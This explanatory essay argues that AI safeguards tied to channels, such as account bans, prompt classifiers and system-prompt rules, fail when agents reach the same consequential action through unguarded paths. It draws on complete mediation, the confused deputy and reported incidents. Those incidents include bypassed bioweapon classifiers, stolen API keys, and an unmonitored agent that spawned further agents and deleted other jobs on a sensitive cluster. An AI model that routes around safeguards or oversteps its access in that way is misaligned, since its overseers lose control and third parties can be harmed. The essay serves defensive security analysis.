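# Why AI safeguards tied to input channels fail when new action paths appear

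## What a safeguard can be tied to

A safeguard on an AI system is a control meant to keep the system from doing harm or helping someone else do it. Many safeguards are tied to a way into the system. For example, a company may suspend a user's account or filter what people type into a chat window. Others are tied to the harmful act itself. A cloud provider may refuse to delete a database until an administrator approves, no matter which person or program sent the request. The difference between the two kinds was fairly small when language models could only write text. It becomes large once a model can run commands and call services, because the model can then often reach the same result by several routes, and a control on one route doesn't block the others.

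### Agents, tools and credentials

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, calling services or sending messages. The word has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the AI developers' industry group Frontier Model Forum, uses a similar working description: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

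The model inside an agent only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model can request the use of a tool, but a surrounding program, the harness, has to carry out the request. A *tool call* is an agent's request for a program outside the model to do something. The harness passes the request to the right program and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop continues. The model can therefore reach a database only through another program, and a check could go in that program or one behind it.

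Four more terms come from ordinary computing. An *endpoint* is an address where a program accepts a particular kind of request. A *credential* is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a person or program presents to show it is allowed to make a request. An *account* is a service's record of a customer or program, to which the service attaches permissions, bills and bans. A *deployment surface* is a product or setting through which a developer offers a model, such as a phone app, a coding tool or an interface that other companies build on.

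Agents use all of these, though not always tidily. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the usual standard for issuing tokens and delivering them to endpoints. They also ask the public basic questions, including how an agent should prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle authority it exercises on someone else's behalf.

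### One database, four ways to delete it

Suppose a company keeps its customer database with a cloud provider. (The company is invented, though an agent did delete the data of a real one, PocketOS.) There are four ways to delete the database:

- an employee asks the company's chat assistant, which is an agent, and the assistant makes a tool call;
- an engineer, or a coding agent working for the engineer, types a command on a command line;
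- a program sends a request to the provider's interface for programs;
- an administrator clicks a button in the provider's web console.

The deletion is the *consequential action*, the change in the world that a safeguard should prevent or allow only with authorization. Each of the four routes, from request to effect, is an *action path*. A *channel safeguard* inspects or limits one point of entry, such as an account, endpoint, deployment surface or prompt. An *action safeguard* is a control that must approve the consequential action itself, whichever path leads to it.

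If the company adds a filter to the chat assistant that without fail refuses every request to delete the database, the assistant will never delete the database in response to such a request. A coding agent at the command line can still delete it, because the filter doesn't check the agent's actions.

Real products offer both kinds of control for this action, sometimes under nearly the same name. Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud resources based on configuration files. OpenFabr's copy of the Terraform documentation for Google's database service describes a deletion-protection setting that stops only deletions made through Terraform. For protection "across all surfaces", meaning the programming interface, command line, web console and Terraform, it points to a separate setting in the database service. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* explains that this second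 setting applies to the database instance itself, and that attempts to delete a protected instance fail. An engineer who turned on only the Terraform setting could easily believe that the database was also protected from deletion by other routes.

### The condition

Take one consequential action, and let

- P be the set of action paths open to whoever the safeguard should stop;
- G be the set of guarded paths, on which the safeguard makes its decision before the effect happens.

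The safeguard holds only if every path to the action is guarded (P ⊆ G). A single unguarded path breaks it, however good the check is on the others. Guarding every path is not sufficient, though, because the check can still decide wrongly.

In the example, P has four members, and the chat filter gives G only one. The company could close the gap by adding channel safeguards for the command line, the programming interface and the console. G would then equal P, and the condition would hold until somebody connected a scheduling tool that can also delete databases. At that point P would have five members and G would still have four, even though nobody had changed the existing safeguards.

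An action safeguard meets the condition differently. All four requests end in the provider's routine that removes the database, so a check placed there covers every path without anyone having to list the paths beforehand. The scheduling tool's request ends in the same routine, so G grows along with P. Security engineers have long asked for this under the name of complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access to every protected object for authority. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the opposite fault in its public catalogue of software weaknesses as *Improper Protection of Alternate Path*. The entry covers products that fail to protect "all possible paths" to a restricted function.

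Removing paths from P can also satisfy the condition. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) allows for this when measuring which actions a control covers. It classes an action as checked if its path crosses a point where the control decides, prevented if a mechanism outside the control's policy (such as a network filter) blocks the path, and bypassed if neither happens. In these terms, the condition is that no path to the action is bypassed.

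Their counts suggest that this is hard to achieve with the controls that companies mostly deploy. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls, from none at all to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A basic gateway between the harness and its remote tools checks one of the 15 paths. The harness's own permission system checks five. A control in the kernel could check 13, though it detects only low-level events, such as the opening of a file, and cannot link them to a tool call or session. Five paths bypass every arrangement outside the kernel, so combining those controls does not cover them. Most of these results come from analyzing the designs, because the test runs covered only four of the 15 paths. The kernel figure is an upper bound. When Toyoda and colleagues ran an actual kernel-level control on 15 test actions,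 it checked seven and missed eight because it monitored only some of the relevant events.

What a safeguard can prevent also depends on who operates it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people may rely on AI systems, starts from the point that a safeguard can suppress only events that its system controls, and can base decisions only on what it observes. The company's harness can refuse the assistant's tool call, but it cannot block a click in the provider's console. Only the provider can put a check where all four paths join. The organisation that wants the database kept safe is therefore often not the one that could guarantee it.

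Whether a control is an action safeguard therefore depends on which action it is meant to prevent and which paths lead to that action. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that translates the actions of many different agents into one format and checks them before they take effect. Its guarantee explicitly excludes actions that bypass the instrumented programs. The system is an action safeguard if the action to prevent is "deletion by an agent through these programs", but a channel safeguard on a rather wide channel if the action is "deletion". Google Cloud says its setting also has limits, and does not prevent deletion of a backup, or of the instance when someone deletes the whole project that contains it. By default, the protection is on only for instances created through the web console or Terraform, so unless somebody sets the option, whether a new database has its action safeguard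 depends on the channel used to create it.

### Common safeguards and what they are tied to

Surveys of agent security tend to list both kinds of safeguard together. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), for example, groups credentials with narrow permissions, permissions for single tools, spending caps and content filters into one set of protections, and adds human approval for irreversible actions. This is sensible advice for someone building a system, but it doesn't show which paths each safeguard covers. The table sorts seven common safeguards by the paths they cover, using the invented database as an example.

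| Safeguard | Tied to | Path to deletion that it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | One account | Any other account with permission to delete |
| Rate limit | An account, key or endpoint, over a period of time | A single deletion, which is only one request |
| Prompt classifier | Text going into one model | Commands and clicks that never pass through that model |
| System prompt rule | The standing instructions of one deployed model | Other models, scripts and people |
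| Network block | An address or a type of connection | Any connection that still reaches the provider |
| Scoped credential | A list of permitted actions, and a holder | Another credential with wider permissions |
| Approval before deletion | The deletion, if the provider enforces it; one tool, if the harness does | None of the four in the first case, three in the second |

A prompt classifier is a program, often itself a model, that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. The text can come from sources other than the user, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) includes material retrieved by tools and data from the agent's memory among the inputs that such filters examine. The survey also describes attacks that look harmless in the prompt but lead to a malicious action, and for these it recommends checking the model's output.

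A scoped credential is tied partly to actions and partly to its holder. If the chat assistant's credential permits only reading the database, the provider will refuse a deletion from any program that presents it. But that limit doesn't cover the engineer's or the administrator's credential, so the assistant could again delete data if it obtained one of those.

The tie to a holder can fail in a second way, when the holder acts for someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with counterparts in four allied countries, gives a hypothetical case. An organisation lets an agent install software patches and grants it broad write access to the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions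 allow both. The access check answered the question of what the agent may do, when the organisation needed to know what this person may do. (The guidance calls a similar case a confused deputy: a program that someone leads into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.)

Approval before deletion may not be an action safeguard, although it looks like the clearest one in the table. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but concedes that users may click through without reading. Where the confirmation is enforced matters at least as much. If the assistant's harness asks for it, the approval covers only the chat path. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying agents in companies, has the model propose an action and a separate control authorise it, deny it or send it to a person for approval.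 After a denial, the agent may not try to get the same thing done through another tool or agent. This rule is right, but it relies on the agent to comply unless requests made through the other tool also reach a control that has a record of the denial or would make the same decision.

### Defeated and absent safeguards

When a database is deleted despite a safeguard, people tend to say that someone got past the safeguard, which can describe two different failures. A *defeated* safeguard was on the path but gave the wrong answer, as when a chat filter misclassifies a deletion request as harmless and lets it through. An *absent* safeguard was never on the path, as when the chat filter is working well but the deletion comes from the command line.

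MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses distinguishes faulty checks from missing ones. *CWE-863*, "Incorrect Authorization", covers products that perform a check but do it wrongly, such as a medical-records program that relies on a role recorded on the user's own computer. *CWE-862*, "Missing Authorization", covers products that perform no check when someone attempts an action, a weakness that MITRE rates as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. *CWE-420*, "Unprotected Alternate Channel", most closely matches a safeguard that covers one channel but leaves another path open. It describes products that protect their primary channel and give another channel less protection, such as one that locked out repeated password guesses in its graphical interface but not in its programming interface. Incorrect and missing authorization overlap in practice, and several real cases, such as a gateway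 that allowed everything by default, appear under both.

Still, the two failures are found in different ways. Testers find out whether a safeguard can be defeated by sending difficult requests through it. These tests can't reveal a path that bypasses the safeguard, so someone also has to list the paths. According to the catalogue, automated testing of running software has a similar asymmetry, because it may find many or all of the interfaces that require no authorization but may miss faulty checks on interfaces that do.

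The remedies also differ. Let d be the share of harmful requests that a channel safeguard stops among those it sees, and q the share of harmful requests that arrive by other paths. The safeguard then stops d(1 − q) of all harmful requests. With made-up figures of 99% for d and 20% for q, that is about 79%. Improving the classifier until d is 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, while halving q raises the total to about 89%. This calculation treats q as fixed, so it may overstate the safeguard's effect if the people or agents it blocks can look for another path.

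The argument against relying on channel safeguards is that a system may act through a channel that has no safeguard. It would hold even if every classifier, ban and filter worked perfectly on its own channel.

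## The older security principles behind the distinction

Security engineers met the problem of the unguarded path long before AI agents existed, when organisations began to share one computer among many users. When a computer served one user at a time, its operators could keep secret work apart from other work. On a shared machine, different people's programs and data were in memory together, and only the operating system (the program that manages memory, files and devices for other programs) kept them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, found that existing defenses mostly formed a barrier around the computer and its users, made up of physical security, protected communication lines and security clearances. The barrier did not protect against malicious users who already had legitimate access. Anderson concluded that the defense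 against such users had to be in the mechanism that controls what running programs can do, which amounted to a move from channel safeguards to action safeguards.

### Checking every access

It is hard to show that a system is secure, because security is a negative goal. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a designer would have to show that he had anticipated every possible threat. They knew of no complete method for building a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience.

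The one they considered most basic was complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. The checks have to continue when a system is starting up, recovering from a crash or undergoing maintenance. A file that the operating system normally guards is exposed if a repair program can read the disk directly. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since.

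Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at file X. Looking up O'Hara's permission for the file isn't enough to answer this, because O'Hara may be unable to read the file but able to change the list of who can, or to change who controls that list. Each of these is another path to the file. O'Hara will pass the check on reading once the list has changed, so the system must also control who can change the list.

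Anderson had already described a component to do the checking, the reference monitor. It compares every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program with a list of what the user behind the program may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. Nobody may be able to tamper with it, since an attacker who can alter the check can make it approve anything. It must run on every reference. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and have to be as tamper-proof and as well tested as the monitor itself. And it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know whether it decides correctly, or whether it really does run every time. (A language model that approves or refuses an agent's actions has trouble with this last requirement: as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025),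 in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note, nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy.)

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial operating system of the time, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to use a disk or a printer, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check didn't always run. The operating system couldn't serve as the reference monitor itself, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several test attacks on it had also succeeded, which showed that it couldn't protect itself.

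Anderson was wary of treating such test attacks as evidence of security. Every known team of testers had so far broken into its target, and even if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

### Permit lists and block lists

Every check needs a rule for unanticipated cases, and under the principle of fail-safe defaults, that rule is to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind Anderson's report. A *permit list* follows this principle because the system denies whatever is not on the list, whereas a *block list* allows everything that nobody has forbidden.

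A permit list and a block list can express the same policy if the person writing them makes no mistakes, but mistakes in a block list are harder to notice. Someone who leaves a needed item off a permit list soon hears from a user who can't work. If a dangerous item is missing from a block list, the person who wrote it may never find out, because ordinary users don't try that item and intruders don't report their success.

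*Firewalls*, a chapter of the CS 161 textbook from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of 100 machines that each run seven network services, or 700 services in total. Suppose outsiders should be able to reach 20 of them, and the administrator forgets five entries. With a permit list, five services don't work from outside and somebody complains, while with a block list, five services stay exposed. If an employee then installs another service, it starts out closed under the permit list and open under the block list.

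A permit list can therefore deal with a new action path that its author never imagined, but only if that path runs through the check that uses the list. Whether a list permits or blocks is separate from where the check is.

Users report missing entries on a permit list but not surplus ones, so a permission that somebody needed once can stay on the list for years. The principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, is meant to prevent this. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings but can't print the passenger list, so when the police ask for the list, the request goes to the right level of management. Least privilege limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a permission. In the earlier condition (P ⊆ G), least privilege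 removes paths from P, while complete mediation adds paths to G.

### The compiler and the billing file

A system can check every access, apply its rules correctly and still let a user destroy a file that belongs to someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's SYSX directory held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging information. Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they had the compiler record these in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

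SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with debugging information.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject files in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could use a block list to reject BILL by name, but BILL wasn't the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.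 The code for debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its license, which opened a new path to BILL without any change to that code.

Checking more carefully who was asking wouldn't have helped. Let U be the set of files that the customer may write to, and C the set that the compiler's own license covers. While the compiler runs for the customer, the operating system accepts a request for any file in either set. BILL is in C, so the system accepts a request for it, however certain it is about the identity of the customer and the compiler. Tymshare needed one rule that allowed debugging output to go only to files in U, and another that allowed statistics to go only to STAT. The operating system couldn't apply these rules because a request to open a file didn't indicate which of the two jobs it was for.

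This is why Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) had described a related weakness in operating systems 16 years before Hardy's paper. In most of them, a service routine couldn't determine which program had called it, so it couldn't check whether the request was proper. An AI agent that reads text from strangers while holding its user's permissions is in a similar position. This is part of the danger of prompt injection, in which an AI follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user.

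Tymshare's first fix let the compiler choose, for each request, whether to use its own license or the customer's permissions. If the compiler chose the customer's permissions for debugging output, the request for BILL would fail, as it should. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The rules also became complicated. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

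### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler used its license on BILL without selecting that license. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use the term *ambient authority* for permission that applies to whatever a program does, without the program naming which permission it is using. They compare it to a world in which doors have no keys and open when the right person walks up. Unix file permissions work like this. A program asks for a file by name, presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. If a program can't tell its permissions apart, it has no way to reserve each one for its proper purpose.

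Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging information. A customer without access to BILL could not hand over a capability for it, so the compiler would not need a list of sensitive files.

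Capabilities don't make confusion impossible. Miller and colleagues concede that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can go wrong much as Hardy's compiler did. A capability also wouldn't stop a customer who actually had write access to BILL from ruining it. Hardy's report that capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones calls for some caution as evidence that the remedy is practical, because he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS relied on capabilities. But his diagnosis of the compiler's problem doesn't depend on that claim.

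### Firewalls, login sessions and copied keys

These concepts are harder to apply to some everyday safeguards, such as firewalls. A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world, and it closely resembles a reference monitor. Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick's 1994 definition, quoted by Elon University, has three parts: all traffic in both directions passes through the firewall, only authorized traffic gets through, and the firewall is immune to penetration. The first and third parts match two of Anderson's requirements. The definition omits his requirement that people be able to verify the firewall, and according to the CS 161 textbook, people generally don't verify it. Firewall software has had bugs that let attackers through, and the rules quickly become so complex that they may not do what the operator believes.

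In practice, not all traffic passes through the firewall. An employee may attach an unsecured wireless access point to an office computer, or bring in a laptop that picked up malware in a hotel. The textbook still counts a firewall as a reference monitor, which is reasonable if the goal is to control packets crossing the link between the two networks. If the goal is to control the deletion of a database, the firewall is a channel safeguard, because someone inside the network can delete the database without crossing that link.

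A login check establishes who somebody is, and a website then usually remembers the answer for the whole session, which can be long. The final July 2025 version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* recommends that users log in again after no more than 30 days at the lowest level of assurance, and makes an inactivity timeout optional at that level.

Login alone is not complete mediation, because it happens only once. Whether a revoked permission stops working right away depends on what the website stores at login. If it stores only the user's identity and looks up the permissions at each request, an administrator who loses the right to delete databases on day 2 can't delete one on day 3. If it copies the permissions into a 30-day session, the former administrator can keep deleting databases for another 28 days. Even if the website looks up permissions at each request, its evidence that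 the person at the keyboard is the one who logged in may be a month old.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same compromise in hardware. Searching a list of authorized users at every memory reference would be slow, so the processor searches the list once and keeps the result in a fast register. If the owner then removes someone from the list, that person's running programs keep their access unless the system clears the registers and forces a new search.

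In some systems a capability is just a string of bits, much like the keys and tokens that programs present to online services today. If a programmer copies one into a configuration file, the string still identifies an object and carries the authority to use it, but it doesn't include the purpose for which that authority was given. The first holder knew the purpose from the request that came with the capability, and someone who finds the string in the file doesn't have that request. Saltzer and Schroeder describe three other problems with capabilities that anyone can copy: the owner can't withdraw a copy, can't stop its holder from passing on others, and can't easily find out who has one.

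Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems don't work this way. These systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't write one into a file as text. A program can pass a capability only to another program that it already has a capability to reach. The owner of an object can also hand out a capability for a go-between, which forwards requests to the object. Telling the go-between to stop cuts off everyone who received a copy. Saltzer and Schroeder had discussed a similar device, but thought it would help only slightly with controlling the spread of copies and finding out who has them. Miller and colleagues seem right about systems that enforce these rules throughout. The rules do little for a company that keeps a token in a text file, because anyone who can read the file can use the token.

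### What complete mediation costs

The standing objection to complete mediation is that real systems only approach this ideal, and lose speed and convenience as they do. Plenty of evidence supports this. Anderson explained that operating systems ran with memory checks suspended because this was most efficient on the hardware of the time, and that restricting them through software would have slowed them considerably. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a popular system that saved space by allowing only three entries on a file's access list: the file's creator, one group, and everybody. Frequent checks can even be counterproductive when they involve people. NIST prefers sessions to constant requests for credentials because tedious procedures encourage users to find workarounds.

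Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings", and they didn't expect designers to follow every one everywhere. If part of a design violates a principle, the designers should review it and make sure that they have dealt with the trouble or that it doesn't matter. An exception can then be acceptable, as long as somebody knows about it. Engineers who keep permissions in a fast register know that they can no longer withdraw them immediately, and they know how to restore that ability. Similarly, Anderson could say exactly where GCOS III stopped checking.

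The Air Force couldn't rely on its shared computers to keep users apart, so it paid for separate computers and for clearing every user of a system for the most highly classified information on it. Anderson estimated that his development plan might reduce the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

The objection is right about the burden of checking every access, but the principle can still help find gaps. A more serious limitation is that complete mediation reveals only unchecked accesses. It wouldn't have exposed the fault in Tymshare's compiler, because the operating system did check the request for BILL. To find that fault, a reviewer would also have had to ask whose permission each request relied on.

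## Safeguards tied to accounts, endpoints and deployment surfaces

An AI company that sells access to a model over the internet rarely knows who is using it. It sees a request arrive at an endpoint with an account credential, and it ties most of its controls to that endpoint and account. In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a plan for keeping its newer models from helping people build weapons. The safeguards in the plan included classifiers that run while the model is answering, monitoring of conversations afterwards, and controls on who gets access. All of them act on traffic that arrives through channels the company knows about.

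### How these controls work

An identity check ties an account to a person or organisation, usually through a document, a phone number or a payment card. Companies often do this once, when a customer signs up. From then on they treat whoever holds the account's password or key as that customer.

If a customer breaks the rules, the company can ban the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those months, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.4%, since many people won't appeal. The total is also a poor measure of how many people used the accounts or how much harm the bans prevented, because Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its rules on supported countries as well as for misuse.

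A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. If the cap is r requests a day for each account, someone with n accounts can make nr, so the limit constrains a person only to the extent that extra accounts are hard to get.

Regional blocks turn away customers from certain countries based on clues such as their network or billing address, but these clues can give the wrong location. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, yet its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who used Claude while targeting roughly fifty organisations.

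Companies also switch on classifiers for named products. Fortune (2026) reported that the biology and cybersecurity restrictions on Claude Fable 5 openly redirect the user to a less powerful model. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to interrupt far fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful ones. Retraining improves the classifier's decisions about the traffic it receives, but the classifier is a separate program that runs alongside the model, and a different setting in the serving software can leave it out. Companies sometimes do this on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, generally released models ship with classifiers, while some outside organisations test pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

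These controls depend on two assumptions. The first is that the company knows every way to access its system, since it can put a classifier or a limit only on access points it knows about. The second is that each account represents one actor, which is false when one person holds many accounts, when a thief uses someone else's account, or when one account serves many people the company doesn't know.

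### The gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

AI developers pay many people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and they use the results in training. Anthropic does this through human-feedback platforms, where many of the workers come from outside vendors. In May 2025, the company first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons. These classifiers did not run on any of the platforms' traffic until April 2026, as Anthropic disclosed that August in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose.

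The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a flag, a marker on a request that controls how the serving software handles it. This flag, which Anthropic meant only for internal use, switched off the blocking. A plausible reason for such a setting is that researchers who measure a model's dangerous abilities need to see its unfiltered answers. But the human-feedback traffic also carried the flag. The flag switched off logging too, so nothing from the platforms reached the reviews that Anthropic ran on other traffic.

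One setting controlled both blocking and later review, so all harmful requests in the flagged traffic escaped both layers without anyone having to defeat either. With independent errors, the result could have been very different. For example, if the classifiers missed 5% of harmful requests and the review missed 20% of those (both figures are made up), only 1% would escape both.

The remaining control was the vendors' vetting of their workers. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for attackers in the less demanding of its two weapons scenarios, which involves known rather than novel weapons. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults.

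After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

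This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Red-teaming was the job that Anthropic thought an attacker could have got. If the 30 came from those 378, and 19 of the 378 were real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about one time in five. The search also started from what people typed, so it may have missed harmless-looking questions that drew dangerous answers.

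Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the overall rating of low biological risk reasonable for now, but disputed that short interactions generally give an attacker little help, because someone may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems and a single answer could then make a substantial difference. How reassuring the short conversations are depends on whether people developing weapons need help with many problems or only a few, and the transcripts don't show which.

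Anthropic had published an earlier Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The company later said that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report did cover the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model or its filters to let through many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic's May 2025 analysis had a similar emphasis and drew on red-teaming, automated evaluations and a programme that paid outsiders to find flaws. Such tests were unlikely to reveal traffic that never reached a classifier. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that the person had literally bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak that got through.

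Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, and a case in the same report offers some support. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and people noticed only after it had deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. The monitoring still doesn't cover every employee. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

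A second problem with the feedback platforms emerged in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that programs use to access a service. The contractors used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was exposed this way for about two weeks without any blocking classifiers for biology. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the path the same day. But the path had been open for several weeks by the time the outsider's tip prompted this response.

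### Stolen keys and spare accounts

Unlike the contractors, many of the people in Anthropic's September threat report had no connection with the company and used its customers' keys. The report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They also stole victims' AI keys during their break-ins. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a nonprofit they had already breached. Three weeks is a long time for groups that work this fast. In another intrusion, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

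A politically motivated hacker described in the same report used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks. The hacker switched among several keys, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

Anthropic says criminals can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and have the activity appear under the owner's name. The last of these is the most damaging for account controls. The owner has passed the identity check, is in a supported country and has a history of ordinary use, so every check on the account can be correct about the owner without revealing anything about the person sending the requests. Tymshare's compiler had much the same fault, because it used a valid permission for someone who didn't have it. Disabling a stolen key can also interrupt the owner's service.

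Resale further weakens the link between accounts and people. Brokers buy stolen keys and session tokens (the credentials a service issues after a login) and supply them to fraudulent resellers, who switch to a new set when one is used up. Banning one of these accounts removes a little of the reseller's stock but doesn't stop the reseller's customers. Some of those customers are victims too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

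Criminals can also create verified accounts. A group that had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial companies used automated tools to register on exchanges and marketplaces, pass the identity checks and store the verified accounts for later. It also tricked people into completing real identity checks and took over the verified sessions. An AI developer that relies on the same kind of sign-up check has the same weakness, although the companies the group registered with weren't AI developers.

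For an attacker whose accounts keep getting banned, accounts are a running cost. If a new account costs c and lasts T days before the company bans it, staying online costs c/T a day. A $50 account that lasts ten days costs $5 a day. Banning it after five days doubles the daily cost, and a stricter identity check raises c. Both measures work reasonably well against someone who has to buy accounts. But for a thief who is already inside a victim's network and finds a key there, c is close to zero, and faster bans hurt only if the thief runs out of keys.

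Anthropic banned accounts associated with the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Changsha group, and added monitoring to catch related activity. In the ShinyHunters cases, it also worked with victims, industry partners and the authorities to address the threat. Investigating a suspicious account can therefore help the victims of a theft, even where the ban itself does little to hinder the thief.

Controls on access to the most capable models worked better. The group that manufactured accounts also attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The threat report describes only one case of misuse involving Fable or the Mythos-class models, in which someone extracted a model's outputs to train another model. That is encouraging, though Fable 5 became available only partway through the period the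 report covers. The report also includes only cases that Anthropic caught and considered notable, so it can't show what share of misuse Anthropic's account controls stop.

### The second login factor and the older mail protocols

Email providers met a similar problem some years earlier and could measure it. Many organisations began to require a second factor at login, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen or guessed password would no longer be enough. Staff saw the new prompt in the browser and in up-to-date mail programs, so it was natural to conclude that every mailbox was now protected.

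But mail servers also accepted connections through older protocols, the rules mail programs follow to fetch and send messages. In their traditional form, the program sends a name and a password and the server accepts or rejects them, with no step for requesting a code. Many organisations left these protocols on to keep old programs and office equipment working. Someone with only the password could then read the mail, even though the second factor still worked on every login that went through it.

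In 2020 Microsoft, which hosts email for many organisations, published figures from its own sign-in records. More than 99% of password-spraying attacks, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, used the older protocols. So did more than 97% of credential-stuffing attacks, which try passwords leaked from other services. Accounts were compromised 67% less often in organisations that had turned the older protocols off than in those that had left them on.

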